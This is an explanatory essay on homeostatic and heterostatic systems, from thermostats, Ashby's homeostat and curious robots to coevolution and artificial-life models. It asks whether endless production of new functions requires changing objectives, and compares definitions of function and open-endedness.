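# Homeostatic and heterostatic systems, and whether endless novelty requires changing goals

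## Goals, feedback and the question of endless novelty

A homeostatic system, such as a thermostat, has a drive that it can satisfy, and it then settles into a stable state or behaviour. A heterostatic system has no stable resting behaviour, because settling creates pressure to move on. An example is a learner whose interest in a thing fades as they master it. The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan used the two words in 2007 to classify mechanisms that might make a robot curious. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) applied them to open-endedness, roughly the continual production of novelty without a final plateau.

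The distinction bears on the claim that only a system whose objectives change can keep creating new functions for ever. A part or behaviour has a new function when it does something that nothing in the system did before, and persists because it does so. For instance, feathers that had kept an animal warm came to hold it in the air. An objective is the top-level standard that scores or selects a system's behaviour, while a goal is a particular outcome that the system pursues for a time. Goals can therefore change while the objective stays the same, and a drive can continue for ever without either changing.

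### Feedback, set points and fixed points

A thermostat set to 20 °C in a room at 18 °C detects a gap of two degrees and turns the heater on. When the room reaches 20 °C, the thermostat turns the heater off. If somebody opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat turns the heater on again. Engineers call this negative feedback, in which a device measures the result of its own action and acts against any deviation from the set point. The set point, here 20 °C, is the value at which a regulator is meant to hold a variable.

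In cybernetics, the study of control systems, this loop explains how a machine can have a goal without foresight. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, an encyclopedia entry by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn, compares a goal to a stable equilibrium, a state to which a system returns after a disturbance. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom without doing any work, whereas a heated room in January would drift towards the outdoor temperature if the heater stopped burning fuel. The bottom of the bowl is also a fixed point, a state that the system's dynamics leave unchanged. A behaviour can be a fixed point too, if a system that enters it never leaves.

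A system with a fixed goal can be constantly active. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a heat-seeking missile chasing a fast enemy plane. Its goal of zero distance to the plane never changes, but it has to keep changing course because the plane does. Constant activity is therefore poor evidence that a system has changed its goal, let alone its objective.

### A robot in a room

Suppose a small wheeled robot is in a room with a charger, a ball, some blocks and a window onto a tree. The robot learns by reinforcement. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over time it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The policy is the rule that determines the robot's next action from what it senses, such as "if the battery is low, drive to the charger".

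Suppose first that the reward rises as the battery fills. The robot wanders until it finds the charger, then learns to drive to it and stay, because no other action does better at full charge. This robot is homeostatic. If somebody hides the charger behind the blocks, the robot will have to find a new route, perhaps an ingenious one, but it will then stay at the charger again.

Now let the designer take out the battery reward and reward surprise instead. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, contrast exactly these two cases. A search for food or water to keep the metabolism in balance is their typical non-intrinsic motivation, and a search for surprising situations, "whatever they are", is their typical intrinsic one. Intrinsic motivation in this sense is a drive whose reward depends on how experiences compare with what the agent knows or can do, whatever those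 experiences are about. The simplest version of the reward is

r = C × E

where E is the prediction error, the distance between what the robot predicted and what then happened, and C is a constant. Say the robot pushes the ball, predicts a roll of 2 metres and sees a roll of 1.4. The error is 0.6. Fifty pushes later it predicts the roll to within a few centimetres, the ball yields almost no reward, and the blocks have become the better prospect. Whatever the robot settles on, learning drains the reward from it, and this makes the robot heterostatic. Its objective has not changed at all. The formula is the same in the first minute and in the thousandth hour.

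That description assumes that the robot can learn to predict what happens in the room. Oudeyer and Kaplan mention a leaf in the wind as something very hard to predict. A robot with this formula might well stay at the window watching the tree indefinitely, because its prediction errors there would never fall. In a room without such noise, the robot would eventually predict everything and have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

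The third robot chooses its own projects. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe the design as two levels of action on two time scales. At the upper level the robot picks a goal, some configuration of its senses and motors that it will try to bring about. At the lower level a "know-how" module plans the movements and learns from the attempt. When the attempt ends, perhaps because time has run out, the robot measures how far the result fell from the goal. One of their reward rules pays for improvement:

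r = C × (previous miss − present miss)

Suppose the robot's project is to roll the ball to the foot of the window. If it misses by 80 centimetres on one try and by 50 on the next, it earns 30 units of reward (with C = 1). Once it hits the spot every time, it earns nothing more from that project. It then chooses further goals based on the progress it expects to make on them, such as stacking two blocks and later three. Its projects would change from week to week, but the same rule selects all of them, and the robot cannot change that rule.

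So the three robots differ in kind, and none of them changes its objective. To do that, a robot would have to rewrite its own reward formula, for example by scoring its projects on how much they helped a second robot instead of on progress.

| Robot | Does it come to rest? | Do its goals change? | Does its objective change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks its charger | Yes, at full charge | No | No |
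| Seeks surprise | Not while it can still learn something new | It sets itself no particular goals | No |
| Chooses its projects | Not while some project still improves | Yes | No |
| Rewrites its reward formula | Depends on the new formula | Usually | Yes |

### Fitness and coevolution

Evolution works on populations, and fitness corresponds to reward. In biology, fitness is an organism's success in leaving descendants, while in software it is often a score a programmer writes. To evolve a walking machine, the programmer can simulate a few hundred designs, measure how far each walks in a minute, copy the best with small random changes and delete the rest. Principia Cybernetica Web counts such a fitness function as a goal in the most general sense because it ranks some states above others. When no available change makes the walker go farther, selection only removes departures from the winning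 design, much as the thermostat removes departures from 20 °C. Guttenberg and colleagues therefore call evolution "essentially homeostatic" when fitness is a fixed function of each organism's own genes.

In coevolution, each population is part of what the others must adapt to. Guttenberg and colleagues use the example of plants that compete for sunlight. A plant gains only by growing out of its neighbours' shade. A height of two metres is enough among one-metre plants but not among three-metre ones, so when some plants grow taller, the others must adapt again. Such populations may never settle. They can follow one another in cycles, fluctuate chaotically or advance together like a travelling wave, and Guttenberg and colleagues class these dynamics as heterostatic.

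Whether the objective changes in the plants' case depends on how it is defined. The winning height differs in every generation, while the advantage of escaping the shade stays the same. Coevolution therefore supports the claim about changing objectives if the objective is the winning height, but not if it is getting light. Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from this choice of definition.

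### Artificial systems that stall

Life on Earth has produced photosynthesis, eyes, flight, immune systems and language, and shows no sign of stopping. Since the early days of computing, researchers in artificial life have built evolving populations of programs, hoping to see the same continuing invention on a small scale. The programs copy themselves with errors and compete, so they have the basic ingredients of Darwinian evolution, but they usually produce a burst of novelty and then stop. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* recounts how *Tierra* and *Avida*, two well-known worlds of self-copying programs, generated a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, found that most such systems reach a quasi-stable state rather quickly, after which nothing qualitatively new appears, and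 that none had been interesting enough to make its researcher unwilling to turn it off.

Later papers give much the same assessment. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) described the open-endedness of biological evolution as "out of reach" of the models of its day, and *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) took the continuing difficulty as a sign of deep blind spots in our understanding of how organisms arose. Natural evolution has not been shown to be endlessly novel either, since nobody has watched it for an unlimited time. Guttenberg and colleagues write only that it "gives the impression" of open-endedness, and they point out that isolated parts of it do saturate, meaning that they keep running but stop producing anything new.

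The models reviewed in *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) are a recent exception, or close to one. In these models, patterns of any size compete, and the higher-scoring pattern copies itself over the loser. The score comes from a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking number. Because patterns can always get bigger, and the number of possible patterns grows very quickly with size, there is nearly always a higher score to find. The first model showed somewhat bounded growth, and a later prototype on a grid did not adapt meaningfully. The latest main version, which treats each connected cluster of cells as an individual, shows continuous adaptation and unbounded growth.

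This system keeps growing under a scoring rule that never changes, which counts against the idea that any fixed score must bring growth to an end. But the growth is in the size of the patterns, and a bigger pattern with a higher hash value does not necessarily do anything new, so the result does little to settle whether a fixed score can keep producing new functions. Fitness also depends on more than the score. The population's average score rises at first, then falls as crowded patterns begin to interfere with one another, so a pattern's survival depends partly on its neighbours.

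### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

The strong claim is that novelty must eventually run out unless objectives change. Guttenberg and colleagues come close to this claim in discussing neural networks that rearrange their own structure while the task stays constant. Such a network finds new ways to respond to the same pressure. In their example, an agent trained on the strategy game *StarCraft* cannot decide to take up knitting. For the rules of the game to change fundamentally, they write, "the objective function or pressures must also be part of those dynamics". This differs slightly from the strong claim because it concerns changes in the rules, which may be only one route to endless novelty. The word "pressures" also allows for coevolution, where the objective arguably stays the same.

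A single system that kept inventing new functions forever under a fixed objective would refute the strong form of the claim, that endless novelty requires changing objectives, but any real experiment stops after finitely many steps. A long run of inventions can make the strong form look doubtful without settling it, and a stalled run shows only that one system stalled. The strong form therefore has to rest largely on argument. Researchers can test the weak form, that changing objectives helps, by running the same system with and without the change.

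Horiguchi and Sayama did something similar with relative scoring, which resembles a changing objective, although the hash function itself stayed the same throughout. In some contests, they scored the two rival patterns as a pair, so that a pattern's chances depended on its opponent. With 30 runs of 2,000 steps at each setting, the number of distinct pattern types was highest when about two-fifths of the contests were scored this way. When all of them were, and rivals could meet from anywhere on the grid, the patterns stayed small and simple.

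Neither form implies that changing objectives are sufficient for endless novelty, and they are not. A thermostat whose set point is reset at random every hour will have a changing goal for as long as it lasts, but it will never do anything except heat a room. Taylor lists five requirements for continued evolution, which he regards as sufficient together. Only one of them covers a changing adaptive landscape, meaning a shifting pattern of which variants do better than others. The other four are individuals that reproduce robustly, a medium that permits practically unlimited diversity, the ability to produce offspring more complex than their parents, and mutational paths from one viable form to the next.

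Generative adversarial networks are a less artificial example than the dice. One neural network, the generator, produces fake images or other samples, and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator's target moves whenever the discriminator improves, so Guttenberg and colleagues count its objective as part of the system's dynamics. But they also describe how, even with a moving target, generators often jump from one part of the data to another without ever covering the whole. They cite work by Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin in which the networks' internal settings could cycle even though the output seemed to have converged.

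A system can also keep repeating itself when it has no objective. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had large language models repeatedly rewrite short programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain ran for 300 rewrites, and the experimenters accepted every valid one, good or bad, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that the chain had already visited. Most of the remaining variation came from swapping details, such as "left" for "right", within the same few templates. An older method, which replaces a random branch of the program with a randomly generated one, showed no comparable convergence. The repetition came from how the variation was generated, and changing the objective would not obviously have fixed it. A fixed objective is therefore only one possible reason why *Tierra*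 or any other artificial world stops producing novelty.

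## What "homeostatic" and "heterostatic" have meant

"Homeostatic" originally described how a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady. "Heterostatic" is newer and has at least three meanings, so a system can be heterostatic under one writer's definition and homeostatic under another's.

### Bernard, Cannon and the set point

In the nineteenth century the French physiologist Claude Bernard observed that most of an animal's cells never touch the outside world. They sit in blood and other fluids, which he called the internal environment, and the body keeps these fluids steady by continually compensating for disturbances. Bernard connected this steadiness with freedom from outside conditions. For example, a mammal can hunt on a frosty night because its muscles stay warm, while a lizard has to wait for the sun to warm it.

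The Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon coined "homeostasis" in the 1920s. He chose the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant a condition that varies within limits. A healthy person's blood sugar, for instance, moves between roughly 4 and 8 millimoles per litre over a day of meals and exercise. Cannon also expected several mechanisms, acting together or in turn, to keep each variable within its limits. When somebody gets cold, the blood vessels in the skin narrow, which reduces heat loss, adrenaline makes the body burn fuel faster, and eventually the muscles shiver.

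In the 1940s Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics made homeostasis their standard biological example of negative feedback. In doing so, they arguably narrowed the idea. A thermostat has a single set point, whereas Cannon described ranges within which no value is the target and nothing needs correcting. This leaves more room for behaviour, so an animal can regulate many variables and still be very restless. A person with normal blood sugar, for example, may be asleep, playing chess or building a boat, and the regulation of blood sugar favours none of these.

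### Ashby's self-adjusting machine

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby kept Cannon's ranges and built a machine based on them. He called the few quantities that an animal must hold within limits to survive, such as body temperature, "essential variables". His homeostat, from 1948, had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet whose angle represented an essential variable. The centre was the magnet's safe position.

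Every unit sent out a current that depended on its magnet's angle, both to the other three units and back to itself. Sixteen connections therefore determined how the magnets moved. Leaving out the finer mechanics, one can write this as

dx/dt = A x

where x lists the four angles and A is a table of sixteen connection strengths. With some tables, a nudge to one magnet dies away and all four return to the centre. With others the nudge grows until a magnet reaches the end of its travel.

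Ashby added a second, slower loop. When a magnet strayed too far from the centre, a relay moved a switch to its next position, which replaced part of A with values Ashby had drawn from a table of random numbers. If the new connections failed as well, the switch moved again. The switches stopped once all four magnets stayed within their limits. The four switches had 25 positions each, so the machine had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations to try.

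Ashby called such a system ultrastable. He could reverse a connection, so that a current that had corrected a deviation now made it worse, and the machine would take a while to reach settings that worked with the reversed connection. He could also train the machine by forcing a magnet past its limit whenever it gave a response he did not want, which moved the switch again and replaced the settings that had produced the response.

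An ultrastable machine changes its own parameters but not its objective. The builder sets the limits on the magnets' angles that determine when the switches move, and the machine doesn't alter those limits. A system can therefore rewire itself in ways its builder did not foresee and still be fully homeostatic. The machine also comes to rest as soon as it can. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter compared it to a cat by the fire, which stirs when disturbed, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

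### Selye's steady state and Klopf's maximum

Accounts usually credit the endocrinologist Hans Selye with coining "heterostasis" in a 1973 article. Some credit Cannon, perhaps confusing the word with "homeostasis", which he did coin. However, *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (Klopf, 1972), a US Air Force report dated 3 March of that year, had already used "heterostatic" in its subtitle and defined the term. Someone else may have used the word before either Selye or Klopf.

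Selye's meaning came from his work on animals under continued strain. His early paper *A Syndrome Produced by Diverse Nocuous Agents* describes three stages. The animal first shows a general alarm reaction. If the injuries or drug doses stay relatively small, the animal then builds resistance, and its organs return practically to normal. After another one to three months of the same treatment, it loses this resistance and dies.

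By 1973 Selye was using "heterostasis" for a new steady state that a doctor induces by activating the body's dormant defences with a treatment. The body needs this when ordinary homeostasis cannot cope with a strain and it has to hold steady at a higher level of defence. *Heteros*, Greek for "other", refers to that higher level. A patient who is heterostatic in Selye's sense is in a steady state, and so would count as homeostatic under roboticists' definitions.

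A heterostat in Klopf's sense is a system that seeks a maximum. He held that animals, including people, are heterostats because their neurons are. The argument started from an analogy that he admitted was less than rigorous. Brains and societies are both networks of adaptive elements, so a neuron may resemble a person. People, according to Aristotle, aim at happiness in everything they do, so neurons may be pleasure seekers too. Klopf then put a physical quantity in place of pleasure. He counted excitation of the cell as pleasure and inhibition as pain, and proposed that each neuron tends to maximise

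excitation received − inhibition received

In the proposed mechanism, the consequences of a neuron's firing can change its synapses for about a second afterward. If further excitation arrives in that time, the excitatory synapses that contributed to the firing grow stronger, and the neuron becomes more likely to fire on the same inputs. If inhibition arrives, the inhibitory synapses that were active grow stronger, and the neuron becomes less likely to fire on them. Over many repetitions, these changes tend to raise the difference between excitation and inhibition, without any neuron having to represent a purpose.

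Klopf accepted that animals regulate their temperature and water. He treated homeostasis as a subgoal, necessary but not sufficient for reaching the maximum. In his model, the limbic system and the hypothalamus excite the brain's control centre when its decisions lead towards homeostasis and inhibit it when they lead away. He also suggested that survival may be less central to living things than people had assumed.

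His 1982 book *The Hedonistic Neuron* took the idea further, and some reinforcement learning researchers still use the word in his sense. For Pilarski (2014), in *Aligning homeostatic and heterostatic Perspectives*, heterostatic behaviour is the maximisation of reward. Pilarski also points out that a designer can convert a homeostatic problem into a heterostatic one and back again. His example is a simulated robot that receives a negative reward in proportion to how far its reflex sensors stray from their set points. The same trick works for the thermostat. Let

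r = −|x − 20|

where x is the temperature of the room. At 18 °C the reward is −2, and at 20 °C it is 0, the highest possible value. A controller that maximises this reward does what a thermostat does.

The conversion in the other direction is less exact. Some learning systems compare each reward with a running average of their past rewards, and Pilarski suggests that one might see this as minimising divergence from a steady state. But the average rises as the system improves, whereas a thermostat's set point stays the same however well the heater works. Pilarski doubts that aligning the two views is useful as a default. Still, the conversion shows that Klopf's distinction depends partly on how someone writes the objective and does not determine whether the system will come to rest.

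### Motivations that resist settling

The robotics meaning comes from a dispute among psychologists. In the 1940s Clark Hull explained behaviour by drives, which are needs such as hunger that arise from a deficit in the body and that an animal acts to reduce. Others proposed adding drives to explore and to manipulate things. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration works differently. Kaplan and Oudeyer adopt his objection in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, writing that the tendency to explore is "never satiated" and is not a response to a disturbance of the body. They describe a toddler who bangs a toy car on the floor, loses interest, and walks over to tear up a magazine. The child had no bodily imbalance that playing with the car could correct.

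In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) describe Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction between homeostatic and heterostatic motivations. An agent can satiate a homeostatic motivation, and its behaviour then reaches some equilibrium. A heterostatic motivation "topples the agent" and prevents it from occupying habitual states.

This is a separate distinction from the one between intrinsic and other motivations. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a reward for familiarity,

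r = C / E

where E is again the prediction error and C a constant. The better the robot predicts a situation, the more it earns there, so it will typically not explore. They still count this motivation as intrinsic, because it depends on how experience compares with prediction, and they connect it with "cognitive homeostasis". An intrinsic motivation can therefore be homeostatic.

A single agent can combine the two types, as Yu and colleagues' algorithm does, so the word "heterostatic" may describe only part of an agent. The homeostatic part of their algorithm learns to predict the outcomes of the agent's behaviour, so that familiar outcomes lose their value, much as food does for somebody who has eaten. The other part rewards the agent for the learning itself, which sends it towards outcomes that it does not yet predict. Yu and colleagues compare this to a game in which a catcher learns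 to anticipate a thrower's aim, and the thrower keeps the catcher busy by devising new throws. They also work out that if the agent were rewarded for unpredicted outcomes alone, and not for progress in learning, its policy would contract towards a single action with no variation. In their experiments, agents with boredom, which used the full combination, consistently built better models of their surroundings than other curious agents did.

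Guttenberg and colleagues also credit the distinction to Oudeyer and Kaplan, but restate it in terms of dynamics. They call a motivation homeostatic if a stationary behaviour (a fixed point) globally optimises the motivation function, and heterostatic if there are no stable fixed points. Internal tensions cause the instability, as when a curious agent tries to predict accurately while taking actions that make its predictions fail.

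Under this definition, some systems are neither homeostatic nor heterostatic. For example, a walking robot may get stuck with a mediocre gait that no small change improves. The robot is not heterostatic, because the gait is a stable fixed point, but it is not strictly homeostatic either, because the gait does not globally optimise anything. It is more natural to drop the requirement of a global optimum and call the robot homeostatic.

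A deeper difference between the two readings is that satiation is a property of the drive alone, whereas fixed points depend on the drive, the learning rule and the surroundings together. The same curious robot may therefore have a resting behaviour in one room and none in another.

### Four hard cases

Thirst ought to be the easy case. Let D be the distance between the water in the body and the amount it needs. On a drive-reduction theory, the reward for a drink is

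r = D before drinking − D after drinking

Somebody who is 600 millilitres short and drinks 400 earns 400 units. Once D is zero, another glass earns nothing, or less than nothing if it overshoots. The drive is satiable and therefore homeostatic. The fixed-point reading is harder to apply, because the body keeps losing water, so the water level falls, rises with a drink and falls again without settling on one value. The policy, "drink when thirsty", can stay the same, however. Guttenberg and colleagues write of policies and strategies being stable or unstable, and on that understanding thirst is homeostatic. Looking for the fixed point in the water level instead would make thirst heterostatic, which nobody intends.

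Klopf's maximiser is heterostatic by his definition. But if the neuron's net excitation has a maximum, and its synapses reach an arrangement that keeps it there, any change would lower the quantity the neuron maximises, so the arrangement persists. This is a stationary behaviour that globally optimises the motivation, which is what Guttenberg and colleagues call homeostatic. The behaviour of the robot that drove to its charger and stayed there was homeostatic in the same sense.

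Removing the upper limit on a system's reward does little to produce endless novelty. Suppose a machine earns a point each time it presses a button, with no limit on its score. No number of points satiates it, but its policy is fixed. It presses the same button for as long as it runs and does nothing new after the first press.

The third case is a system that cycles forever through the same three states. Suppose the robot in the room has three pastimes: pushing the ball, stacking the blocks and watching the tree. Its interest in each equals the number of minutes since it last did it, and every minute it chooses the most interesting one. After the first round, it repeats the three in the same order. It never settles on one, because the pastime it has just done is always the least interesting. It therefore has no fixed point, and Guttenberg and colleagues explicitly include such limit cycles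 among heterostatic dynamics. If each pastime counts as a goal, the robot's goals change every minute, but it does nothing new after the third minute.

The satiation reading is less clear here. The robot keeps leaving each of its habitual states, but the cycle through the three is itself a habit, and nothing pushes the robot out of it. The side-blotched lizards of California show a similar cycle. Males with orange throats take territory from males with blue throats, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males successfully guard their mates against the yellow ones. Each type gains when the type it beats is common, so the frequencies can keep cycling. The types coevolve without settling, but the cycle by itself adds no fourth type.

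The robot with three pastimes keeps no lasting record of what it has done, so the ball becomes interesting again merely because time has passed. Guttenberg and colleagues describe the general problem in evolving systems that can maintain only one dominant behaviour at a time. Such a system loses its memory of earlier behaviours as it moves on, so at best it wanders between old states, with no long-term preference for new ones. A robot whose interest falls as it learns does better, provided that it remembers what it learned, because a ball it has mastered will not become interesting again by itself.

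Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *Intrinsically motivated machines*, call the situations in which a robot's predictions are improving fastest "progress niches", and they note that these niches disappear as the robot learns to predict them. Once a curious robot in a finite room without noise has no niches left, standing still is as rewarding as any other action.

On the fixed-point reading, the robot was heterostatic while it learned but no longer is. It now has resting behaviours, though they are weak because nothing would return the robot to them if somebody pushed it. On the satiation reading, the drive is still heterostatic because it has not been satisfied, and the robot would start learning again if somebody put a new toy on the floor. The fixed-point reading is more informative here about endless novelty because it takes account of the room, and even an insatiable drive produces nothing new once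 the room has nothing left for it to work on.

| Case | Klopf: does it seek a maximum? | Satiation: can anything satisfy it? | Fixed point: does it have a resting behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | No, it restores a balance | Yes, a drink | Yes, if the policy is what counts |
| Klopf's neuron with a ceiling | Yes | Unclear: only the maximum itself | Yes, at the ceiling |
| Three pastimes in rotation | Yes, it picks the highest interest | Not for more than a minute | No |
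| Curious robot in a finite room | Yes, it maximises reward | No | Not until it has learned everything |

The most useful definition of "heterostatic" combines the two later readings. A heterostatic system never comes to rest, as Guttenberg and colleagues have it, and is under pressure to move on, as Oudeyer and Kaplan have it. The robot with three pastimes rightly meets this definition, so being heterostatic cannot be enough for endless novelty.

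### Set points that move

None of these definitions requires a system to change its goals. Klopf's neuron maximises the same difference throughout its life, and a curious robot can use one formula throughout. Selye's definition comes closest, because the patient's body ends up maintaining a different level, but a doctor's treatment causes that change and the body then holds steady again.

Physiologists call regulation with changing set points "allostasis". They introduced the term because no single set of steady conditions suits an animal all its life, or even all day. Blood pressure is lower during sleep than during an argument, and in a fever the body maintains a temperature that it would normally bring down. An allostatic body changes its goals in the sense that it holds its variables to different values at different times. But at each value it still regulates in the way Cannon described,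 and a recurring fever does not give the body a new function each time.

An animal's own behaviour can also shift its set point. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* presents a theory of reward that assumes a fixed set point. The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, so it leaves out the reward of novelty. The paper suggests that future work could let the set point adapt to experience. This might explain drug tolerance, in which repeated doses raise the level that the body treats as normal. The user's behaviour has then changed the user's goal, which leads to a larger dose of the same drug.

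## What counts as a novel function, and as producing them without end

A body that adapts to a drug has changed its set point without gaining a new function. Deciding whether a system keeps gaining new functions requires a definition of function. Philosophers have two main definitions, which can give different times for when the same function began.

### Two accounts of function

A heart constantly pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping is its function.

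The selected-effect account, which grew out of the philosopher Larry Wright's work in the 1970s, explains this by history. It identifies a trait's function with the effect that explains why the trait exists. Animals have hearts because pumping blood, unlike making a thumping sound, helped their ancestors leave descendants.

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account, which defines a part's function as whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, regardless of the part's history. In an explanation of how oxygen reaches the muscles, for example, the heart's function is to pump blood.

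The two accounts can disagree about when a trait gains a new function. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, give the example of feathers, which first regulated temperature and later served for flight. Suppose that a small feathered dinosaur jumps from a branch to escape a predator, and the feathers on its arms, which had only kept it warm, slow its fall. On the causal-role account, the feathers have a new function from that jump, because they contribute to the animal's capacity to land safely. On the selected-effect account, they do not have it yet, because slowing falls does not explain why the animal has feathers. Suppose next that animals with longer arm feathers survive more falls, and that after 500 generations long feathers have become common for this reason. Slowing falls is now a function on both accounts. The selected-effect account places the function's origin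 somewhere within those 500 generations but gives no exact date.

The causal-role account lets us recognise a new function sooner, but it is also very permissive. Under it, the heart's thump has a function because it contributes to a doctor's capacity to diagnose a faulty valve. An observer who is free to choose any capacity can keep finding new functions in almost any system indefinitely.

A third account, from *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012), limits the choice by defining a part's function as its role in sustaining the whole organism and treating its other effects as side effects. On this view, the feathers gained their function as soon as they saved an animal's life. The account is harder to apply to machines. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that a hammer or thermostat gets its function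 from a user or designer, while an organism's parts help to maintain the organisation that keeps them working.

The selected-effect account is the most practical for evolving programs and learning robots, because selection or learning retains some behaviours for their effects. Behaviours that a program retains only when they raise a fixed score can still have different functions. Biologists likewise treat seeing and filtering blood as different functions, although eyes and kidneys both raise fitness. If we said that the only function of the retained behaviours was to raise the score, a fixed objective could never produce a second function, but only because of how we had chosen to describe functions.

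New functions do not require new parts either. Kauffman and Roli mention that the crystallins, proteins in the lens of the eye, originated as enzymes. A count of new proteins could therefore miss a new function.

### Changes to the model and to its concepts

Some new functions seem more radical than others. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, sort novelties by how much of a scientist's description of the system they require changing. That description has two layers, a model and a metamodel. The model states which kinds of thing the system contains and how they can vary. The metamodel supplies the concepts for building such models, much as a map's key lists the symbols the map can use.

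Variation is novelty within the model, such as a larger finch beak or a change in the price of an existing product. Innovation changes the model but uses the same concepts, as when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence requires a new concept, as when single cells first form a multicellular organism. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence. Variation does not count, because any working car varies a great deal without changing its structure.

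Taylor, in *Routes to Open-Endedness in Evolutionary Systems*, builds on this scheme and distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness:

- Exploratory open-endedness is the continuing production of adaptive novelties that the existing model can describe, such as new combinations of gene variants.
- Expansive open-endedness continually adds to the model while using existing concepts, for instance when metabolism starts to use a newly synthesised chemical.
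- Transformational open-endedness continually introduces new concepts. Taylor's possible examples include winged flight and vision.

Taylor differs from Banzhaf and colleagues in two ways. He counts exploration as open-ended, because a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to visit all its adaptive points within the lifetime of the universe. He also compares every novelty with the scientist's original model, whereas Banzhaf and colleagues update the model as novelties appear. They count the first multicellular organism as emergence but later ones as innovations, because the updated model already includes the concept. Taylor classes them all as transformational.

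Taylor's analysis also bears on whether objectives have to change. He divides evolution into three processes: genes generate an organism, the organism's surroundings determine how well it reproduces, and reproduction introduces variation. The second process, which he calls evaluation, is the nearest thing in evolution to an objective. A programmer can build it into the system so that it evolves with everything else. But Taylor finds that his analysis of these processes explains only exploratory open-endedness. To explain the other two kinds, he looks more tentatively to the building blocks of organisms and the laws of their environment. If he is right, letting the evaluation evolve would not by itself produce anything like flight.

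Some definitions of open-endedness already rule out a fixed objective. Banzhaf and colleagues note that the "end" in "open-ended" can mean a stopping point or an aim. A roll of the dice has no aim but soon stops, while a system stuck in a cycle never stops. Banzhaf and colleagues favour a definition in which the process continues and has no specific objective. López-Díaz and Gershenson go further and define open-endedness as a system's reconstruction of, among other things, the norms that define its future viability. On either definition, a system with one fixed objective is not open-ended, whatever it invents. The claim that endless novelty requires changing objectives is therefore worth testing only if "endless" means that the novelty continues and assumes nothing about objectives.

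### Novel and learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on a system that produces a sequence of things, called artifacts, and an observer who tries to predict them. The definition mentions neither objectives nor evolution. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions.

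Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

The first condition means that, at any point, the observer will later see something that is harder to predict. The second means that seeing more of the past always improves the observer's predictions. Hughes and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a television that shows random noise. The observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, and then nothing on the screen is novel. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, every switch may be a surprise, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

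Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. It also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles may find the series open-ended until they start to forget the early ones. The article on the chain rule, for example, stops making sense once they forget what a derivative is.

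The example of feathers can help compare the three schemes. Suppose a biologist is working at a time when feathers only insulate. The biologist's model lists the types and lengths of feathers, and the metamodel contains concepts about body coverings and heat. A second observer predicts what the animals will be able to do.

| Change | Level of novelty | Kind of open-endedness, if such changes continue | For the observer |
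|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers grow a centimetre longer | Variation | Exploratory | Easy to predict |
| A new type of insulating feather appears | Innovation | Expansive | Harder to predict |
| Feathers carry an animal through the air | Emergence | Transformational | Very hard to predict from insulation alone |

When bats later evolve flight without feathers, the updated metamodel already includes the concept of flight, so their flight counts as an innovation under the first scheme but is still transformational under Taylor's. The observer who predicts abilities can learn from earlier cases, and powered flight is less surprising after seeing animals glide. But flight alone does not make evolution open-ended for this observer, because the definition applies to the whole sequence and something less predictable must always follow.

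None of the three schemes measures function directly. For example, a second seed-eating finch that lives just as the first does would be an innovation without a new function. Taylor comes closest, because he requires exploratory and expansive novelties to be adaptive. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the observer chooses which errors count, and some choices allow very dull novelty.

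### Novelty without function

Guttenberg and colleagues give the example of mutations in a stretch of DNA that codes for nothing. If the stretch is infinitely long, mutation can keep producing new sequences forever. These mutations don't change how the organism behaves, so the diversity is infinite but has no function.

This DNA can even pass the test of being novel and learnable. Suppose an observer predicts that every future copy will match the latest one seen. Mutations accumulate, so the prediction is worse for a copy 1,000 generations ahead than for one 100 generations ahead. The prediction improves when the observer sees more recent copies. If all mutations are equally likely, the expected share of wrong letters keeps rising towards three quarters without ever reaching it, so both conditions hold. An observer who instead predicted what the organism can do would find nothing new, so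 an observer looking for new functions has to score predictions about functions.

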